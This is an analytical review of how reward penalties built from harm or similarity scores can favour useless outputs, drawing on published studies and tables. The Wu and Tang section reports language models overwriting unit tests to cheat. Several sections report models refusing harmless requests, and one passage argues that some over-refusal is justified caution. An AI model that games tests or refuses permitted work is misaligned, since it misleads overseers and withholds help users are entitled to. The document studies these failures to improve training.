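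A penalty based on log-likelihood can favor gibberish over a polite reply. Suppose a developer trains a small language model on toxic text and penalizes answers according to their total log-likelihood under it, so that a lower score means a smaller penalty. A 20-token insult might average −1.5 per token, or −30 in total, and a polite 20-token reply might average −2, or −40 in total. Twenty tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would average about −10.8, or −216 in total. Replacing the insult with the polite reply lowers the score by 10, and replacing the polite reply with gibberish lowers it by another 176. Each added token also lowers the total, so longer replies tend to score lower whatever they say.

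The usual remedy is to penalize the difference between a reply's log probabilities under two models, log P_toxic − log P_ordinary. Gibberish is improbable under both, so its score is near zero, while a polite reply scores slightly below zero because it is more probable under the ordinary model.

### Similarity to a goal minus similarity to an unwanted scene

Developers often use two sentences, one describing a goal and the other an unwanted scene. The reward adds similarity to the first and subtracts similarity to the second. In an invented example, a robot has to put plates on a shelf. The goal is "plates stacked on a shelf" and the unwanted scene is "broken plates on the floor". The last column uses a hinge penalty, which subtracts nothing until similarity to the unwanted scene exceeds 0.25.

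| Camera frame | Similarity to goal | Similarity to unwanted scene | Difference | With hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot placing a plate | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Blank wall | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Under the plain difference, the robot scores higher facing the wall than working. The image of the working robot is fairly similar to the unwanted scene because it has plates in it, even though nothing is broken. By turning its camera to the wall, the robot loses 0.10 in similarity to the goal but gains 0.14 from the smaller penalty. Working would score higher if the penalty's weight were below about 0.71, but a developer has no obvious way to know that number beforehand. If the reward used only the negative sentence, facing the wall would score higher at any weight.

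The same question arose in relevance feedback, a text-search method that Joseph Rocchio described in 1971. A user marks some results as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the program moves the query toward the average relevant document and away from the average irrelevant one. Textbooks suggest a weight of about 0.75 for the relevant documents and only 0.15 for the irrelevant ones. Relevant documents tend to resemble each other, whereas most documents in the collection, relevant or not, are unlike the ones marked irrelevant.

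Maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998, is designed to reward dissimilarity. A search program picks results one at a time, and subtracts from each candidate's relevance its greatest similarity to any result already on the list, because a near-copy is no use to the reader. An off-topic page can't easily get onto the list just by being different, since the program chooses only among documents that an earlier search returned as relevant.

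### Teaching a car with two sentences

In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated car on a difference of this kind. Their goal sentence was "the road is clear with no car accidents" and their unwanted sentence was "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The score was half the similarity to the goal sentence minus half the similarity to the unwanted one.

The second sentence is arguably worth including because "drive safely" covers too many scenes for a similarity score to capture well, while a collision is concrete. *DriveMind* (2025), which reviews rewards of this type, adds that a reward with only a goal sentence may favor ambiguous or unsafe scenes that partly match the goal.

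Huang and colleagues also offer a short proof that maximizing the difference makes the car both more similar to the goal and less similar to the unwanted scene. This claim is too strong, because the difference also rises when both similarities fall, provided the unwanted one falls further. That is how the blank wall gets the higher score. Something close to this happened in one of their test drives. As the car left the road, its similarity to "the road is clear" fell, but so did its similarity to "two cars have collided", and the score stayed roughly flat. They attribute this to the sentences describing collisions rather than road boundaries.

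The car didn't learn to drive into fields, because the similarity score is only one part of the reward. Huang and colleagues first clip it to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Any frame above the upper limit earns the same, so the clipping puts a ceiling on the dissimilarity bonus. (The narrowness of the range also shows how little CLIP similarities vary.) They then use the result to set a target speed:

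speed reward = 1 − |speed − score × top speed| / top speed

When the score is 1, as on a clear road, a parked car earns 0 and a car at top speed earns 1. When the score is 0, as before a crash, the parked car earns 1. The speed reward is also multiplied by three factors for keeping to the lane and pointing the right way, so a car that is badly off course earns almost nothing, even if the picture looks safe.

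Huang and colleagues tested the two sentences separately, in one of the few ablations of a negative similarity term. The table gives the share of test routes the car finished and its average speed when it collided.

| Sentences in the reward | Success rate | Collision speed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.75 | 1.47 km/h |
| Unwanted scene only | 0.77 | 0.94 km/h |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.02 km/h |

Adding the negative sentence helped, and on its own it did about as well as the goal sentence. But all three versions kept the clipping, the target speed and the lane factors, so the comparison shows the value of a negative sentence only in a reward that already limits how much that sentence can distort it.

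Without those limits the results were much worse. LORD, an earlier method, gives a reward of 1 minus the similarity to an unwanted scene. When Huang and colleagues ran it in their simulator, the car averaged 0.08 km/h. Cars also averaged under 0.5 km/h with three methods that used only a goal sentence, and with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, which contains no dissimilarity bonus. The low speeds are therefore more likely to come from too little reward for making progress, which all these methods had in common, than from LORD's negative sentence. Adding a speed reward to LORD raised the average to 18.1 km/h, but the car collided in 92% of training episodes.

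### Penalizing a concept inside the model

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a concept direction to discourage cheating on programming problems. They trained two small language models with GRPO, giving 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also overwrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it. Without a countermeasure, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) came to cheat on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%.

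To find the direction, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, a person plans to close support tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and plans to fix the problem in the other. They computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 of these pairs. This direction separated cheating answers from the rest very well, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance.

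During training, each answer's shortcut score s is compared with the scores of the other answers to the same prompt:

z = (s − mean) / max(standard deviation, 0.1)

Wu and Tang tried two penalties, both applied before group normalization so that the normalization wouldn't cancel them:

additive: r′ = r − α·max(z, 0)

multiplicative: r′ = r·(1 − α·σ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

Both make no adjustment for answers with below-average shortcut scores. Wu and Tang chose this because rewarding low scores could teach the model a second trick, suppressing its shortcut score. In this report's terms, they removed the dissimilarity bonus and set the threshold at the group's average.

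Suppose four answers in a group all receive a reward of 3.5 and have z-values of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With α = 2, the one-sided additive penalty followed by group normalization gives advantages of −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. A two-sided penalty, r − αz, would give −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training would reinforce only the answer farthest from the concept. The one-sided penalty also raises the advantages of the three unpenalized answers, because it lowers the group's mean, but it raises all three equally.

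The main results, with α = 2, were these:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheating | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Wu and Tang measured the share of problems solved without access to the tests, so cheating can't inflate this share. For comparison, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% after training in which it couldn't cheat.

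They attribute the gap to the multiplicative penalty subtracting most from answers with high rewards, while the additive one subtracts the same amount whatever the reward. The formulas suggest a further reason. For any positive z, σ(z) is above 0.5, so at α = 2 the multiplier is negative and a positive reward becomes negative. Suppose 15 of 16 answers cheat with the same shortcut score and one makes an honest attempt that compiles but fails. Each cheating answer then has a z of only about 0.26. The additive penalty lowers its reward from 3.5 to about 3.0, which is still above the honest answer's 0.5. The multiplicative penalty lowers it to about −0.4, so the honest answer has the highest reward in the group. This also fits the drop in Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2 in the multiplicative version.

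When the threshold is the group's average, some answers exceed it even if no model cheats, and at α = 2 the multiplicative penalty eliminates their rewards too. This did little harm in practice. When the models had no access to the tests during training, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplicative penalty and 15.2% without it.

The reported experiments vary the form and strength of the penalty but don't include a two-sided version, so they can't show how much the one-sidedness contributed. They also don't settle whether a model can learn to evade the score. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction barely moved during training, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty, where there was no incentive to move it.

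### Toxicity scores

*Text Detoxification* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites toxic sentences. The reward weighs a classifier's probability that the rewrite is non-toxic against how well the rewrite keeps the original meaning. Since the probability of being non-toxic is 1 minus the probability of being toxic, rewarding it is equivalent to subtracting a toxicity penalty. The reward uses the probability rather than the logit, so a rewrite with a 1% chance of being toxic can gain at most another 0.01 from this term, before weighting.

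Group normalization can make even a toxicity difference of about 0.01 matter. If every rewrite in a group keeps the meaning equally well, but half have a toxicity of 1% and half have 0.01%, dividing by the standard deviation gives the more toxic half an advantage of −1 and the less toxic half an advantage of +1.

The table shows some of the results that *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) gathers for GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, continuing passages from a standard set of prompts. Variety is the share of word pairs that aren't repeats, and perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model.

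| Method | Chance of a toxic continuation | Variety | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 25.4% | 0.87 | 25.6 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 0.80 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.80 | 12.5 |
| DPO | 2.6% | 0.76 | 21.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 0.84 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 0.84 | 32.4 |

PPO, Quark and DPO retrain the model. Only PPO directly maximizes a numerical reward; DPO learns from pairs of better and worse texts, and Quark from texts sorted by score. All three made the text less toxic, less varied and more predictable. GeDi and DExperts leave the model unchanged and use other language models to change its word choices as it writes, and they made the text less predictable. Variety would be expected to drop if training favored bland text, but none of these comparisons changes only the shape of the penalty, so they don't show whether a dissimilarity bonus caused the drop.

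The best-known side effects of detoxification were reported in two 2021 studies, neither of which used a penalty subtracted from a reward. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods: further training on non-toxic text, GeDi, choosing the least toxic of ten outputs, and PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. The study measured how well the detoxified models predicted non-toxic tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

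Before detoxification, the model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. Human raters also found that every detoxified model was more likely to change the subject when given an opening in African-American English.

The cause was the data used to train the toxicity classifier. Annotators often mislabel African-American English as toxic, and many toxic comments mention minorities because they attack them. A classifier trained on this data gives higher toxicity scores to the dialect and to words that name minority groups. Xu and colleagues expect the same bias in any method that steers text with such a classifier, which should include subtracting a penalty based on its scores. A dissimilarity bonus would make the bias worse, because a friendly sentence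 about a gay couple might score 0.2 for toxicity, and the model could still increase its reward by leaving out the couple.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reached similar conclusions with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Prediction worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for African-American English than for White-aligned English.

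Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs. After the strongest detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The researchers doubted that lowering the automatic score further would make the text less toxic to people, and thought it might only add to the side effects.

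The two studies used filters that treat distance from toxicity differently. Xu and colleagues generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic, which favors a score of 0.001 over one of 0.005. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four and stopped at the first with a score below 0.01, which treats those two scores alike. Comparing these rules on one model would be an easy way to test what is lost by favoring the extra distance, but the studies used different models and classifiers.

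Some recent work cleans up training data instead of building a penalty into a reward. *UniDetox* (2025) uses one model to generate text that can make other models less toxic when they train on it. For GPT-2, this lowered toxicity while keeping perplexity and accuracy close to the original model's. The results of DExperts and two other steering methods varied more from model to model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic documents using a small model trained on toxic text together with a larger ordinary model. It samples 18 rewrites of each document and keeps the highest-ranked one.

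### Negative prompts in image generation

Image generators show most clearly how a push away from something can continue when that thing is already absent. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt. These models handle negation badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking Stable Diffusion for a nineteenth-century gentleman without a mustache, which almost guarantees a mustache. So users type "a mustache" into a separate box, the negative prompt, and at every step the program subtracts a fixed multiple of the direction that leads toward mustaches.

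This happens while the model is generating and involves no reward or training, but the mathematics is close to that of a linear penalty. Write p for the probability that the image x, as it stands, contains the unwanted thing. Koulischer and colleagues show that ordinary negative prompting amounts to sampling images with weights proportional to

P(x) / p^λ

The logarithm of this is log P(x) − λ log p, so the program subtracts λ times a score, log p, that has no lower limit. An image with p = 0.01% gets 4.6λ more than one with p = 1%, although neither is likely to have a mustache. In some cases the weights add up to infinity and don't define a probability distribution. The push also tends to be strongest in images unrelated to the negative prompt, where it should be weakest.

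Dynamic Negative Guidance replaces 1/p^λ with (1 − p)^λ, so the same drop in p from 1% to 0.01% adds only about 0.01λ to the logarithm. In practice, the program multiplies the push by p/(1 − p), which is 9 when p is 90%, 1 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. The program has to estimate p as it goes, from how well the ordinary and negative predictions account for each step.

Koulischer and colleagues tested both methods on prompts such as "English breakfast". With "egg" as the negative prompt, both removed the egg. With "the view of a skyline", which is unrelated to breakfast, ordinary negative prompting altered parts of the picture, including a teacup, while the dynamic method left it almost unchanged. They used only five prompts and didn't use an object classifier to check that the unwanted things were gone.

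An earlier method, *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), uses a cutoff instead of a probability. For each element of the image's internal representation, it compares the prediction for the user's prompt with the prediction for a list of unsafe concepts, and it applies the push only where the first minus the second is below a threshold. It also omits the push during the first steps to preserve the overall composition. *VSF* (2025) notes that the element-by-element comparison lets Safe Latent Diffusion treat parts of an image differently, whereas Dynamic Negative Guidance varies its strength over time but applies it to the whole image.

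*Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly the unwanted concept is present and compares that estimate with a threshold τ. It pushes away from the concept only when the estimate exceeds τ, and the push is proportional to the excess, much as a hinge penalty is.

They compared the methods on 1,000 everyday captions, with nudity as the unwanted concept. They used FID, a distance between two sets of images, to measure how much each method's pictures differed from the unguided model's, so lower is better here. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the oldest of the three models.

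| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negative prompt | 51.7 | 44.8 | 35.8 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 56.0 | 50.3 | 34.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 36.1 | 44.8 | 35.5 |

On the oldest model, the threshold kept harmless pictures much closer to the originals. Dynamic Negative Guidance did worse than the constant push it was meant to improve on. Safe Latent Diffusion also did worse, scoring between 57.1 and 62.6 depending on its settings. Choi and colleagues argue that p is hard to estimate for free-form prompts because "everything except nudity" isn't a well-defined category. The push can then stay partly on when it should be off. On the two newer models, the threshold method did little or no better than an ordinary negative prompt.

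## Harmlessness classifiers and refusals

A chatbot can lower its harm score on almost any question by refusing to answer, like the robot in the plate-stacking example that could lower its penalty by facing a blank wall. "I can't help with that" contains no chemical names, instructions or insults, so a harmlessness classifier will usually score it close to zero.

### Why refusals collect the largest bonus

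The table below uses invented probabilities of harm for a helpful answer and a refusal. The last two columns show how much more reward the refusal gets from the penalty at λ = 1, depending on whether the developer subtracts the probability or the logit.

| Question | Harm score of a helpful answer | Harm score of a refusal | Refusal's gain (probability) | Refusal's gain (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
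| How to bake bread | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 2.3 |
| Which cleaning products not to mix | 20% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 7.8 |
| How to poison a neighbor | 90% | 0.01% | 0.90 | 11.4 |

Developers want the model to refuse the question about poisoning. If a helpful answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, a penalty on the probability makes refusal score higher on the cleaning question when λ is above 5, but on the bread question only when λ is above about 1,100. Over-refusal should therefore appear first on borderline questions. A penalty on the logit is less selective. At λ = 1, it would favor refusing to explain how to bake bread, because refusing reduces the penalty by 2.3 points, which is more than any answer can earn for being helpful.

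Refusals are also reliable, an advantage that doesn't depend on the slope of the penalty. The same sentence works for every prompt and its harm score hardly varies, while an attempt at a careful answer sometimes turns out worse than intended. Unrelated remarks and blank responses share this advantage, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* lists them alongside refusals as easy ways to earn a safety reward. But a chatbot that has already had some safety training often refuses, so reinforcement learning has plenty of refusals to reinforce.

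Over-refusal in a finished product is weak evidence about the reward used to train it. In 2023 a user asked Claude 2.1 how to kill all the Python processes on a server, which is a routine way of stopping programs, and the model apologized and said it shouldn't recommend harming processes. Lambert warns against blaming such failures on training alone, because companies also give their chatbots standing instructions and filter the messages going in and out. Models can also learn to refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones by imitating example answers, with no reward involved. Experiments that change the reward and measure the effect provide better evidence.

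### Anthropic's two reports from 2022

The exaggerated caution that Anthropic's researchers saw in 2022, such as recommending therapy to mildly unhappy users, came partly from how they collected their data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that crowdworkers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies at each step, so the conversations got worse. The reward model learned to score the other reply higher, though it was only the less harmful of two answers to a hostile message. The researchers thought this method was good for exploring bad behavior but probably not ideal for teaching good behavior.

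They also found that a reward model trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful. A harm score like this usually favors the less helpful reply, so a chatbot can raise its reward by being useless even when nothing harmful is at stake. Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the proportions. But *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, warns that training on it can make models refuse harmless prompts.

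*Constitutional AI*, published eight months later, adds that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers now wanted an assistant that was never evasive. It would still decline to help with unethical requests, but would engage with them and explain its objections.

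The researchers stopped using human labels for harmlessness. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. The model then critiqued each reply against a written principle and revised it, often several times. In one example, the first reply recommended an app for breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the revision replaced this with a warning that doing so would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. The researchers trained the model to imitate the revised replies. A language model then compared pairs of new replies according to the principles, and its choices replaced the crowdworkers' harmlessness labels in training the reward model. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

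In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting models were less harmful at any given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels. Part of that gain comes from the test itself, because the researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so evasiveness lowered a model's harmlessness score too.

The new method changed which reply got the highest score, but the score still had no threshold. *Constitutional AI* reports that models trained for too long added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This looks like the same effect with friendlier output, since a reply that was already harmless could apparently earn more by sounding more caring. The researchers reduced the problem by making the comparison labels less extreme and averaging over several principles.

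### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares two rewards on the same model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or reason first. The model's developers wanted to show that their safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, could serve as a reward. With a safety-only reward, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

The team took prompts from two categories of the WildJailbreak training set, plain harmful requests and harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defenses, and used none from its harmless categories. The model answered each prompt eight times, and the team dropped every prompt for which the answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 13,700 prompts for training with reasoning and 6,700 for training without it.

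The guard-only reward was the score of 1 or 0 described earlier. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on context, and this reward counted controversial answers as not safe. The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score W from another reward model:

- r = min(−10, W) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- r = min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal
- r = W otherwise

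The team tested with 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from the same collection. They judged safety with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and a separate classifier, WildGuard, to avoid grading the model with the classifier it had trained against. They also used WildGuard to count refusals. The last four columns are general tests of chat quality, mathematics, programming and scientific knowledge. All figures are percentages.

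| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard-v2 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Without reasoning: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Without reasoning: hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| With reasoning: original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
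| With reasoning: guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| With reasoning: hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The team reports one refusal figure for a test set that is nine-tenths harmful prompts, so the refusal column doesn't measure over-refusal. If the figure covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model that reasons first gave about 106 answers that weren't refusals. Even if all of those went to harmless prompts, it must have refused at least 104 of the 210 harmless prompts, or about half. By the same arithmetic, the model that answers directly refused at least 135. Scores on the general tests hardly changed, so the model could still do mathematics and write programs. It seems to have refused mainly prompts that resembled its training data.

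The guard-only reward has no dissimilarity bonus. It also has no task score, so it is the limiting case of a composite reward whose penalty outweighs everything else. Suppose a careful attempt to answer has probability q of being judged unsafe, while a refusal is always judged safe. The attempt receives 1 − q on average and the refusal receives 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever q is above zero.

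Suppose that under the hybrid reward a useful answer has W = 2, a refusal gets −5, and an unsafe answer gets −10. If an attempted answer has probability q of being unsafe, its expected reward is 2(1 − q) − 10q, or 2 − 12q. This is more than −5 whenever q is below about 58%, so the model should attempt an answer unless the risk is higher than that. The same applies to harmful prompts, because the hybrid reward also subtracts points for refusing them. If the 5.3% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the hybrid model refused at most 117 of the 2,000 harmful prompts, yet WildGuard judged 98.1% of its responses safe. In that case, the model must have learned to respond to most harmful requests in ways that WildGuard considered neither refusals nor unsafe.

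The hybrid reward greatly reduced refusals, but Qwen3-235B, the stricter judge, rated only 86.5% of the hybrid model's responses safe, against 99.7% for the guard-only model.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes a similar collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A moderation program scores each answer for harm in several categories, and the safety reward depends on the highest score, s. The reward is 1 if s is below 0.1, and 1 − s otherwise. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused harmless prompts as well. The researchers fixed this by mixing in harmless prompts, which they scored for helpfulness instead of safety. As they raised the share of harmful prompts in the mixture from 10% to 90%, the model became safer and refused more.

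Making the reward flat below a threshold is therefore not enough to prevent over-refusal. If no part of the reward favors answering, a refusal is still the safest choice. These experiments also can't show how much over-refusal the slope of a linear penalty adds. *Safe RLHF* did test a range of penalty weights with a sloped harm score, but it didn't count refusals.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

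*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In the paper's example of how this could go wrong, o3, an earlier reasoning model, gave full instructions for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request read like a physics exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

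The new method judges the answer instead of the request, and its reward is

r = h · s

Here s is a safety score from 0, for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy, to 1, for full compliance with it. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the answer does what the user asked, and can also be high if the answer refuses but clearly explains why and offers a useful alternative.

We can compute the product h × s for the three invented answers in the earlier table by taking h as the task score T and s as 1 − S. The good answer (T = 0.8, S = 0.1) gets 0.72, the refusal (T = 0.3, S = 0) gets 0.30, and the harmful answer (T = 0.9, S = 0.7) gets 0.27. The good answer scores highest, and the product has no penalty weight to tune.

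Multiplication also changes what an answer gains by moving further from harm. Under T − λS, lowering S by 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the reward of any answer, useful or not. Under h · s, raising s by 0.1 adds 0.1h, so a completely useless refusal gains nothing. And if s is already 1 for every answer that complies with the policy, compliant answers differ only in helpfulness. (Multiplying scores has problems of its own, which matter when comparing reward designs.)

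To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture and training except that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. In the main test, each version gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts that could serve either good or bad purposes. The two versions were about equally safe overall on harmless and malicious prompts, though the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal acts.

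Its safe answers also scored higher for helpfulness. On a scale from 1 to 4, the gains were small on harmless and dual-purpose prompts and more than one point on malicious ones. The large gain on malicious prompts doesn't have to mean fewer refusals, because a model can gain two points by refusing more constructively. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and a concrete alternative that advances the user's goal scores 3.

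Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activities, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly unsafe. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, an automatic grader rated the two models about equally safe and the safe-completion model about half a point more helpful.

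The comparison is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying rather than subtracting. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model also learned from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illegal activities to allow high-level information. The refusal-trained model's reward depended on whether it had correctly refused, not on a helpfulness score minus a harm penalty.

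A smaller study, *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026), changed only the reward. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write a short hidden plan before each answer, classifying the request as harmless, an attempt to get harmful content or an attempt to extract secret instructions. One version used a weighted sum of scores for safety, helpfulness, the plan and other qualities. Another used the same scores plus a conditional term, which added 2 points for a safe answer with a correct plan and subtracted 0.5 for a safe answer with a wrong one. The model trained on the weighted sum refused 11.0% of 300 harmless prompts, and the one trained with the conditional term refused 2.0%. The success rate of attacks also fell, from 24.0% to 11.6%.

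The conditional term works much like a penalty on over-refusal. A model loses 0.5 points if it labels a harmless question an attack and refuses, and gains 2 if it labels the question correctly and answers. The study therefore shows that changing how scores combine can greatly reduce refusals, but the improvement may not have come from removing a dissimilarity bonus. The term also gives an unsafe answer with a wrong plan 0 points, more than it gives a safe answer with a wrong plan, so the other scores have to make up the difference.

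### A second penalty, for refusing

Developers can also leave the safety score unchanged and subtract points for unnecessary refusals. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in SAFE-PRO, a method for models that read both pictures and text. In one example, a user shows the model a bottle of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks it to follow the labels. Using either product alone is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. SAFE-PRO trains the model to ask whether the user intends to use them separately or mix them.

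Its reward is

R = 1.0 · safe + 0.2 · helpful − 0.3 · over-refusal + 0.05 · efficiency

The safety score is 1 or 0, and the helpfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The over-refusal score is 1 when the model refuses a harmless request. The efficiency score falls from 1.5 when the model asks no questions to 0 when it asks three, the most it may ask.

In early experiments, Cai and colleagues gave safety and over-refusal nearly equal weights, and the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They don't give figures or a detailed explanation, but the weights may explain it. Suppose the model assigns probability b to a request being harmless. Ignoring the two smaller terms, the average penalty is 0.3b for refusing and 1 − b for answering, so refusing is better unless b is above 77%. With equal weights, that threshold falls to 50%. Many ambiguous requests may lie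 near 50%, where a small change in the model's estimate would switch it between refusing and answering.

On MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look unsafe, the full method refused 19.7% of the time. Without the second penalty, which is for over-refusal, it refused 33.5% of the time, more than the original model's 24.6%. The penalty didn't make the model less safe in a separate test with conversations, where users with harmful intentions succeeded 15.8% of the time with the penalty and 18.0% without it. This is another case where a model over-refused even though the safety score is the same for all safe answers.

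Giving rewards and penalties equal weight doesn't always cause problems. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed amount to the reward when a model refuses a harmful prompt and subtracts the same amount when it refuses a harmless one. For harmless prompts, it also adds points when an answer is more helpful than the average of its group. The paper reports fewer unnecessary refusals and more appropriate ones. The method requires knowing during training which prompts are harmless, and people disagree about this for borderline prompts.

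### When refusing is a deliberate choice

Some over-refusal may be justified as caution. Suppose answering a dangerous request does 1,000 times as much harm as answering a legitimate one does good, and the model can't tell them apart. It should refuse such requests if more than about one in 1,000 is dangerous, even if almost all of them are legitimate. Developers who accept this have set a threshold close to zero, so for them a linear penalty contains almost no dissimilarity bonus.

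Researchers who oppose over-refusal still accept that evasiveness or refusal is sometimes appropriate. *Constitutional AI* notes that evasiveness can be a virtue in some contexts. Yuan and colleagues say OpenAI's old rule of refusing anything close to a request for wrongdoing was appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, which were worse at handling nuance. They also point out that most high-risk questions in biology could come from a legitimate researcher. The Qwen team found that publicly available safety datasets differ on borderline prompts. Some allow them on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others block them in advance.

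The usual reply is that caution should depend on a request's risk, whereas a harm score often depends on its wording. A developer might reasonably want a very low threshold for refusing questions about viruses and a higher one for questions about bleach. Subtracting one harm score with one weight penalizes both at the same rate. Refusals can also do harm, as when a user never gets the warning about mixing cleaning products. A model that refuses based on how a request sounds may protect less than it appears to, since o3 gave the same dangerous instructions to a user who phrased the question differently.

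The two sides also disagree about how much safety the extra refusals add. In the experiments by Yuan, Jampani and Cai and their colleagues, changes that made models more helpful or less inclined to refuse harmless prompts left them about as safe or safer, so at least some of the original caution was unnecessary for safety. The main evidence on the other side is the Qwen experiment, in which the stricter judge rated about 13% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe and almost none of the guard-only model's. A developer could justify choosing the guard-only model for a system that handles mostly hostile requests, but it would also refuse at least half of the harmless ones.

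## Safety as a constraint on average cost

Developers who don't want to choose a penalty weight can instead set a limit on the model's average harm score. In constrained reinforcement learning, they train the model to be as helpful as possible within that limit, and the training program adjusts the weight along the way. This method still has a dissimilarity bonus whenever the weight is above zero, even though going further below the limit isn't part of the goal.

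### How training finds the weight

Write C for an answer's cost, a harm score that can be negative, and d for the limit. The problem is to

maximize E[T] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E averages over prompts and over the model's answers. The usual approach combines the goal and the limit in one function, the Lagrangian:

L = E[T] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

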